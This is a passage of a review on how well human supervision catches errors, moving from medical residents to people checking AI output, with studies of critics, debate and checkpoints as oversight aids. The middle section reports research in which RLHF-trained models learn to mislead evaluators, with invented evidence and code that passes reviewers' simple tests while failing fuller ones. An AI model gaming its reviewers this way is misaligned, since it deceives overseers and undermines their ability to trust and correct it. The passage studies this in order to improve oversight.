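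Another review covered 24 controlled studies of medical trainees and found that closer supervision was associated with better results for patients or better education for the trainees. But those studies were small, mostly not randomised, and had no objective measure of how much supervision the trainees received.

### Malpractice claims

When patients sue, their lawyers and the hospital's insurer collect far more detail about what went wrong than a hospital normally keeps. *Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) used the closed files of five American insurers. Physicians read each file and judged whether an error had injured the patient and which factors had contributed. They found 889 cases of injuries from errors, and trainees had played an important part in 240 of them. A third of the patients in those 240 cases had died.

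| Contributing factor | 240 cases involving trainees | 649 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error of judgement | 72% | 69% |
| Lack of technical competence or knowledge | 58% | 42% |
| Lapse of vigilance or memory | 57% | 58% |
| Lack of supervision | 54% | 7% |
| Problem in handing over a patient | 19% | 13% |
| Excessive workload or too few staff | 19% | 5% |

Most of the gap between 54% and 7% is unsurprising, because fully qualified doctors don't normally have a supervisor, so a reviewer would seldom blame one of their errors on a lack of supervision. The 54% matters more than the gap. In 106 of those 129 cases the attending physician had failed to supervise the trainee, and in another 16 both the attending and a senior resident had.

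The files don't show how much a lack of supervision raises the risk of an error, because they cover only cases that went badly wrong. To work that out, a hospital would also need data on the cases that went well. If residents lack adequate supervision in 10% of all their cases, the 54% figure would mean that a harmful error is about ten times as likely in those cases as in the rest. If they lack it in half of their cases, a harmful error is only about 1.2 times as likely.

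The files also leave out supervisors' successes, since a patient whose doctors caught the error in time has little reason to sue, so they can't provide a detection rate either. Severe injuries are over-represented, and the reviewers knew how each case had ended. Knowing that a patient died makes it easier to conclude that the attending physician should have come to the bedside.

The errors date from 1979 to 2001, and supervision seems to have improved during that time. Reviewers found supervision problems in about three in five of the trainee cases up to 1993 and in just under half of the later ones.

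### Trainees who do not ask for help

*Residents' Ratings of Their Clinical Supervision and Their Self-Reported Medical Errors* (Baldwin, Daugherty and colleagues, 2009) gives a rough idea of how often supervision is inadequate. The survey asked 634 residents at 16 American institutions how often they had cared for patients without what they considered adequate supervision. A third said never in the past year, 47% said less than once a month, and fewer than 10% said more than once a week, down from 21% in a survey ten years earlier.

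This suggests that inadequate supervision is fairly rare, in which case the claims files would point to a large increase in risk. But residents judged supervision by what they thought they needed at the time, while the claims reviewers judged it after somebody had been injured. The reviewers would probably have found fault with many days that the residents considered normal.

Among residents who worked without adequate supervision more than once a month, 39% said that inadequate supervision had led them to make a significant error in the past year, compared with 2% of those who always had adequate supervision. The comparison is partly circular, because residents who felt well supervised would be unlikely to blame an error on poor supervision. The first group was also five times as likely to report an error due to inadequate training and three times as likely to report one due to excessive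 workload. Either poor supervision occurs alongside other problems, or unhappy residents report more problems of every kind.

Residents in the same training programme often disagreed about how well it supervised them. Baldwin and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that some residents need more help than others and hide it because their profession expects them to become steadily more independent. The person a trainee would ask for help is usually the one who grades them, and interviews that Kennedy and colleagues published in 2009 suggest that trainees also worry about losing credibility if they ask too often.

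Pride and fear only partly explain why residents don't ask for help, though. They first have to suspect that something is wrong. If the resident in the pneumonia case never thinks of the man's kidneys, the resident has no reason to call about them. A supervisor who waits for calls will therefore hear about the cases that worry the resident and miss the mistakes the resident made confidently.

Neither of the two randomised trials relied on residents to ask for help. In Boston an attending physician saw every new patient under both arrangements, and in Philadelphia the residents had to report every new admission. That could be why extra supervision made so little measurable difference in either hospital. The trials don't show what would happen in a hospital where attending physicians hear only about the patients residents choose to mention.

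### Where another supervisor would help most

Such a hospital seems to have more to gain. Suppose residents make a serious error in 100 of 1,000 cases. Attending physicians review 900 of the cases and catch 60% of the 90 errors in them, missing 36. Nobody reviews the other 100 cases, which contain 10 errors. If the hospital adds 100 reviews with the same detection rate, it will catch six more errors by reviewing those cases. If it instead reviews 100 cases a second time, it will catch an average of 2.4, and probably fewer, because errors missed in a first review tend to be harder to see.

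The advantage depends on how well residents choose the cases they handle alone. If they make errors in fewer than 4% of those cases and still in 10% of the rest, second reviews catch more errors. The hip fracture study suggests that hospitals can choose such cases well when senior staff help to decide. A resident who decides alone at night will probably do worse, since some of the cases that seem simple are ones the resident has misunderstood.

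Catching an error helps only if someone can still correct it. An attending physician can change an antibiotic in the morning, often before the wrong choice has done much harm. During an operation, a patient can bleed to death while the resident waits for help, so a supervisor has to be close enough to take over. This fits the evidence linking supervision to better results in invasive procedures and emergencies, and the higher death rates among high-risk patients when surgeons overlapped their operations. But most of that evidence is observational, and the studies of veterans' hospitals show that many operations go well without an attending surgeon at the table.

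In the Boston trial, the extra supervision went to patients whom an attending physician had already seen and whose treatment the team could usually still change later in the day. By this reasoning, it should have helped less than almost any other use of the same hours. The trial's uncertain result is therefore a poor guide to what a hospital would gain by reviewing cases that no senior doctor sees.

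## Experiments in which people check AI output unaided

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google researchers put an AI system in the resident's position and gave human clinicians the same job for comparison. The system, g-AMIE, interviews patients by text chat but must not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. After the chat, it writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the note and message next to the transcript, edits whatever seems wrong, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

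Actors played the patients in 60 scripted scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision). The 20 reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. They did not know who had done each interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. Other physicians then judged the results.

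| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct (automated grading) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |
| Reviewer's decision appropriate | 50% | 28.3% | 40% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

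Patients in the AI's cases would have received the best care, mainly because the drafts were better before review. Reviewers can't react to symptoms that nobody asked about, and g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that the scenarios listed as important, compared with 52% and 40% for the two human groups.

The reviewers' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Their edits to both human groups' diagnoses tended to help.

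This can happen even if reviewers treat every draft alike. Suppose a reviewer replaces the diagnosis in a random fifth of cases, and the replacements are right 65% of the time. Accuracy rises by two percentage points if 55% of the drafts were right, but falls by three if 80% were. To improve accuracy when the drafts are already good, a reviewer has to tell which ones are wrong, and these reviewers apparently couldn't do that well enough.

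The reviewers were better at correcting made-up or misremembered details, which were about as common in the AI's notes as in the clinicians'. Vedadi and colleagues read the edits and found that reviewers consistently fixed such details. The transcript was on the same screen, so reviewers could compare the note with what the patient had typed, but nothing on the screen showed whether the diagnosis was right.

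The independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in half of the AI's cases. In 43.3% of cases they thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in the other 6.7% there was too little information for them to decide. Some of the criticism probably reflects ordinary disagreement between doctors. The reviewers also couldn't question the patient, and nobody had told them what tests or services their imaginary clinic could offer.

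Reviewing the AI's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because the AI wrote longer notes. Each review of an AI case took about 60% as long as physicians had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier Google study. At that rate, a physician who only reviewed could handle about 1.7 times as many patients as one who did the interviews. That gain is modest, given that the AI could interview any number of patients at once. A clinic that wanted a larger gain would have to shorten the reviews or skip some.

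The human clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had no training for the unfamiliar task of interviewing patients by text without sharing their opinions. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, warn against treating the results as a measure of clinicians' ability. Actors with a script are also easier to interview than patients who forget things or contradict themselves. Nobody could physically examine the actors.

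Hiding who wrote each note made the comparison fairer but less like a real clinic, where a physician would know that an AI had written the note. Automation bias could have had little effect on reviewers unless they recognised the AI by its long notes. The researchers also did not plant errors, so the study has no detection rate.

### Errors planted in AI drafts and advice

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages, starting from AI drafts, four of which contained a planted error. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply.

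The four errors were about equally hard to catch, so one unusually obscure mistake can't explain the result. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to deal properly with each one, according to a synopsis by epocrates, a medical reference service.

Seven to nine doctors (35 to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing anything. At least four others edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so a clinic could not take edits as proof of careful reading. Three quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

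More than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If faulty drafts are rarer in doctors' own inboxes, doctors could miss an even larger share of them there, because people tend to overlook more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), though doctors would also know some of the patients. To find out whether AI authorship made a difference, researchers would have to put the same errors into drafts that doctors believed a nurse had written.

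*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

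Physicians who received error-free recommendations chose the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received some faulty recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. A broader score, which also gave credit for the reasoning and the proposed tests, was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

These averages understate the harm from bad advice, because only half of the second group's cases included it. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the second group was right about 62% of the time on the cases with bad advice, or 54% using the adjusted gap. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation was probably larger.

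The course evidently did not make physicians immune to the AI's errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it. The trial also doesn't show that physicians would do better without AI. Both groups had access to it, and a model that was wrong in half of all cases would be much worse than the one the researchers started with.

Even so, these physicians seem to have resisted bad advice more often than Biro's doctors caught bad drafts. Qazi's physicians had to reach their own diagnosis and could decide when to consult the AI, while Biro's doctors started with a finished reply. Starting from a draft may explain the difference, as in the Newcastle study of radiology reports, but the errors may also have been harder to catch in one experiment than in the other.

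In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones from every kind of model tested. For a non-agentic reasoning model, the rate of misplaced trust was 27.4% and the rate of misplaced distrust was 52.9%. Telling physicians to trust AI less would not necessarily help, because more suspicion would lower the first rate but raise the second. To lower both, physicians need to get better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity.

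Trials of AI as an assistant point to the same weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than physicians without it, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians made better diagnoses with AI, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. But physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial, so their judgement added little or nothing to the AI's answers.

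### How training can produce convincing errors

Qazi and Biro chose which errors to plant, but a developer who trains an AI system on human approval may unintentionally select for errors that people overlook.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a system to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model has learned to predict which answers people approve of, so if people tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will score those answers highly too.

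Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that people approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is then

pa + (1 − p)f

Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60%. If the system improves until 75% of its answers are correct, approval rises to 70%. Approval also rises to 70% if the system does not improve but people start approving 60% of its wrong answers. The training process rewards both changes equally, and the second may be easier to achieve.

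Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. Correct judgements earned them more money.

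Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. They built one reward model from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other from general votes on a public website where users compare chatbots. In every case, training raised the share of answers people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more correct.

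| Task | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 59% | 35% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general votes | 53% | 30% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 70% | 52% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The detection rate here is the share of wrong answers that evaluators did not approve, which is generous because it counts "unsure" as a detection. Even so, after training, evaluators on the reading task caught fewer wrong answers than they would have by tossing a coin.

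Evaluators tried just as hard after the models were trained, but the answers had changed. On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes before and after training, while the trained models argued more consistently for wrong options and invented more believable evidence. On the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case its program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet often failed the evaluator's first test.

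Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than further training itself, made errors more convincing.

The experiment is now dated, since each model had about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The time limit also made answers to the reading task very hard to check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Someone with three minutes has to rely on the model's argument, which is exactly what training improves. With time to read the whole passage, people would probably have caught many more of the invented quotations. The limit of ten minutes for a short program was less restrictive, and detection remained higher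 on that task.

The programming result applies more widely than the paper's title suggests, because the model was trained without human approval. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests. Developers who train a system on a few simple automated tests could therefore end up with code that also gets past human reviewers, if the reviewers' own tests are as few and simple.

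*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect in other tasks. After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, a 48% increase. In a test about products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This supports the idea that approval and misleading language can rise together. But a count of misleading statements doesn't show how many of them readers would have caught, so the study doesn't replicate Wen's central result.

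Two studies of real projects found little sign that AI-written code causes more trouble after approval than code written by people. We might expect more trouble if current coding systems misled reviewers as badly as Wen's model did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared how often approved changes by agents and by people introduced bugs, and found a significant difference in only one quarter of the period studied. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found no disproportionate rise in fixes after AI-written changes. However, such records contain only the faults that somebody later noticed, and a convincing fault may go unnoticed for a long time.

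### Reviewers who already knew the problem

Expert review of AI work can also succeed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing power for experiments, and it had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results as if for that conference.

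The reviewers rejected both papers. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. In one paper, the agent had looked for signals inside a model that would show when its data had changed. It tried a few, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied and had measured them in a way that might be circular.

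Nguyen and Africa had advantages that few reviewers have. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could notice when a necessary experiment was missing. They knew the earlier research well enough to recognise how little was new. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had no reason to hurry. A conference reviewer may have only a few hours and no experience of the exact question. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which separate committees at the AI conference NeurIPS reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

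But reviewers with this kind of expertise are hard to find in large numbers. The authors reviewed so well because they had already done the research. An organisation that asks an AI system a question nobody has worked on won't find a reviewer who has spent months answering it, and if it could find one for every question, it would need the AI less.

The test was also fairly easy. Both papers were over the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. The agent also gave up its more exciting claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that it had misrepresented its results. A persuasive paper with one false result would have been a harder test.

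The study included only two papers, both bad, so it doesn't show whether these reviewers would have recognised good work by an AI. They might have favoured their own approach to the question, or marked the papers down because they knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but consider the papers too poor for either to matter much.

Reviewers who are new to a question may not notice when an analysis of it is wrong. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same data and reached diverging results. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then read summaries of 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had done them. In 31 of the 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major methodological error.

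They may well have been right about each analysis. Statisticians often have several defensible ways to select data and choose a model, and an agent with a preferred conclusion can pick one that leads to it. A reviewer who sees one analysis at a time cannot tell that another choice could have led to a different result. Nguyen and Africa were better able to question such choices because they had faced the same ones.

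Knowing what the output should say also helps with much simpler tasks. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology for medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just dictated a note can usually recognise a wrong word in it. The paper adds that omissions may still be hard to spot, as they often are in human work.

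### When the comparison with human work is fair

Detection rates for AI work fall in the same broad range as those for human work. Biro's doctors caught roughly a third of the errors in AI drafts, and Wen's evaluators rejected between 30% and 70% of wrong answers, depending on the task and the training. In controlled trials, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in scientific papers, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Developers reviewing human-style code in Braz and colleagues' experiment found one flaw 21% of the time and another 65% of the time.

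These experiments don't show that AI work is as easy to check as human work. Wen's evaluators only had to say whether an answer was right, so they could catch half of the errors on the reading task by guessing. A journal reviewer who guesses will find almost no errors, because any of thousands of sentences could be wrong. The errors also came from different sources, since researchers planted the ones in Biro's drafts and Wen's models produced their own.

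A fair comparison would give the same reviewers AI and human work whose errors are already known, with the same time limit for both. It would need two versions. The first would hide who wrote the work, to measure whether AI errors are harder to see. The second would give everyone identical work and change only the author's name, to measure whether people read less carefully when they think an AI wrote it.

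Vedadi and colleagues came close to the first version but had no list of errors. Some smaller-scale tasks allow a similar comparison. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers judged reports on chest X-rays. They accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists', and thought that 18.5% of the AI's and 17.8% of the radiologists' had missed something. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who read summaries of simulated patient records pointed out 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians.

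Both results suggest that the AI's work was about as good as the humans'. They are weaker evidence of how well people check AI work because, like discrepancy rates, they include only the problems that readers noticed.

One of the 11 inaccuracies shows how easily readers could have missed others. The AI's summary said that a doctor had raised a patient's dose of diabetes medicine because the disease was getting worse. That is a common reason to raise a dose, so nothing in the sentence looks odd. The clinician who caught the error had gone back to the full record, which showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the medicine well, and that the patient had not yet had the blood test for worsening diabetes.

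## Experiments that give the reviewer help

The clinician who caught the wrong reason for the higher dose had opened the full record. Many reviewers never look in the right place, so researchers have tried to help them, usually with more AI. Some aids direct the reviewer's attention, for example by pointing to a suspicious line of code. Others change what the reviewer believes before checking, by presenting the case against an answer or hiding the AI's verdict. A few remove the need to read most of the work.

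An aid needs to make a person more accurate than the AI system alone, not just more accurate than an unaided person. If an AI system is right 90% of the time and a person with help is right 85% of the time, relying on the person's verdict makes the result worse. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

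### Questioning the model

The simplest aid is a conversation with the AI, which lets a reviewer see more than its first answer. Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers without expert help, and the researchers then score the participants' answers against ones that experts would accept.

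One group answered four-option exam questions on specialised subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of some 5,000 words.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person talking to the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

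People who talked to the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores. But each group had only five members, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer in each because the design requires people who know less than the model. The excluded story reader scored 89% without help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it.

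On the exam questions, what participants already knew could explain the whole gain. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 57%. If that person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model gets 57% of those questions right, the score rises to about 76%. Participants scored 75%, so they could have reached that score without catching any of the model's mistakes. They would have needed some other skill only if the model did worse than usual on the questions they didn't know, which is quite possible.

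Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and came to a similar view. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. If questioning the model exposed its errors, longer conversations should have gone better. But harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern is only suggestive. It did not appear on the story questions, where the same calculation predicts 72% but people achieved 77%. Some participants described a useful method for those questions, which was to ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story.

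Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions about topics few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions each. For each question, they guessed, talked to an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the model was right most of the time but not always.

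Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's answers would have scored 75%. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong (37.5%). In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Participants were right on only about 82% of the questions that the model had answered correctly, so they lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

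Before the conversation, half of the participants read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This aid affects what the reviewer believes, because the model's preferred answer is no longer the only one with an argument. The conversation raised the odds people gave the model's answer about threefold if they had read both arguments and about fivefold if they had not. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were right more often than those who had not. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

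The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each one. They first read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into, meant to point them to possible mistakes. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to be useful.

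After up to 16 hours of research each, participants gave answers no more accurate than GPT-4's. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though the increase was smaller than for its right answers. This also happened among participants who earned $15 for every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias. Someone who finds a web page that supports one of the AI's claims may become more confident in its conclusion, much as an attending physician who confirms that an antibiotic treats pneumonia might feel surer about the dose. Bias may not be the only cause, because a mistake that GPT-4 makes may also be common online. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, although two others did very badly.

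### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that reads the work first and lists suspected faults, so the reviewer knows where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in the code so that there would be known errors to find. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

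Contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors wrote fewer comments than CriticGPT and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues were sure that some people could have outperformed CriticGPT, but these contractors were typical of those who rated ChatGPT's work.

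The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and it made trivial complaints much more often than people did. A longer list of suspected bugs is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include an invented one. When contractors started from the critic's list and edited it, their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and contained fewer false claims. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so the AI found most of the problems and the people improved the reviews mainly by removing false alarms.

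CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, contractors who read its comments agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors working without a critic lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This does not necessarily mean that the critic made contractors four times better at spotting errors, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and people who have just read a criticism may be more inclined to find fault.

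CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in a single file. AI reviewers built into everyday coding tools, such as GitHub's, now do this job for whole changes.

### Debate

An AI critic may miss the same errors as the system it checks, or accept a clever but wrong argument. Debate adds an opposing AI system, in the hope that it can expose false claims that would sound convincing if unchallenged.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people judge statements about COVID-19. They chose 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics, so that participants would start with strong beliefs. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model GPT-4o argued against each other. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%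 with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Debate was especially good at protecting correct beliefs. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is an easy opponent, however. In this experiment, people ended up right 84% of the time when the single adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability p, their accuracy would be

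0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This exceeds debate's 70.1% once the adviser is right a little over 70% of the time. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 79%, but they would score 90% if they accepted all its answers. Debate makes more sense as a safeguard, and should help most when nobody knows how accurate the AI is or when its training may have rewarded persuasive mistakes, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

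Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in total, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten little-known scientific and technical topics. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no reliable difference. But people began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages fit a group of about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

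Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. A company that wants to save human time by having a weaker AI system judge the debates can't assume that debate will help the AI just because it helps people.

Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier research suggests that debate works best when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't. When the judge has the same information as the debaters, debate does not consistently beat judges who answer the question directly. An engineer can open every file of the billing software, so debate might add little to the review of a small change. When a change is too long to read, the engineer is more like a judge who can't see the text.

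### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes tests at Google DeepMind of two other ways for people and AI to judge together whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with the most common one.

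The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, and people had to read only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best, so the gain in accuracy might be slightly smaller on new material.

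Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that nobody read. The AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that people read. The other 125 were in sentences the AI rater was fairly confident about. Even perfect human raters would not have corrected them.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the doubtful sentences. Search results with quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for those without help. When the AI was wrong, the evidence did not measurably lower people's accuracy.

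People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, reaching 86%. But when it was wrong they did worse than people without help, and their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Neither stating the AI's confidence nor repeatedly warning people that it could be mistaken prevented this over-reliance. Showing two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people ignored the arguments. A hospital or software company could apply this by showing reviewers the source of a claim before the AI's conclusion about it, just as some screening centres hide the first reader's decision.

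Majority votes from people who saw the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the 89.3% figure used raters from the first round, and people from earlier rounds could take part again with the evidence. In a later round, practised raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a difference, and showing people the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. An aid that works for new staff may therefore need to be withdrawn once they have learned the job.

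### Checkpoints

Another way to use a person's time is to ask for a decision at a few important moments. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with AI agents that did social science. The agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a question, analysed a dataset and wrote a paper in 20 to 25 minutes. In 100 runs, the agents worked without interruption. In another 100, a person had to approve the question, then the method and finally publication, and fixed code took over the data preparation and statistics. Three experts found a critical failure in 72 of the uninterrupted runs and in 16 of the others.

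The person approved the question and the method before seeing any results, so an exciting result could not make a weak method look better. Stopping a hopeless project at the first checkpoint also meant that no one had to review the paper.

Part of the drop from 72 to 16 came from the fixed code rather than human review. Another 80 runs separated the effects of the two changes, with 20 runs for each combination.

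| Share of runs with a critical failure | Checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

The checkpoints seem to have helped with both kinds of code. Overall, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 failed without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

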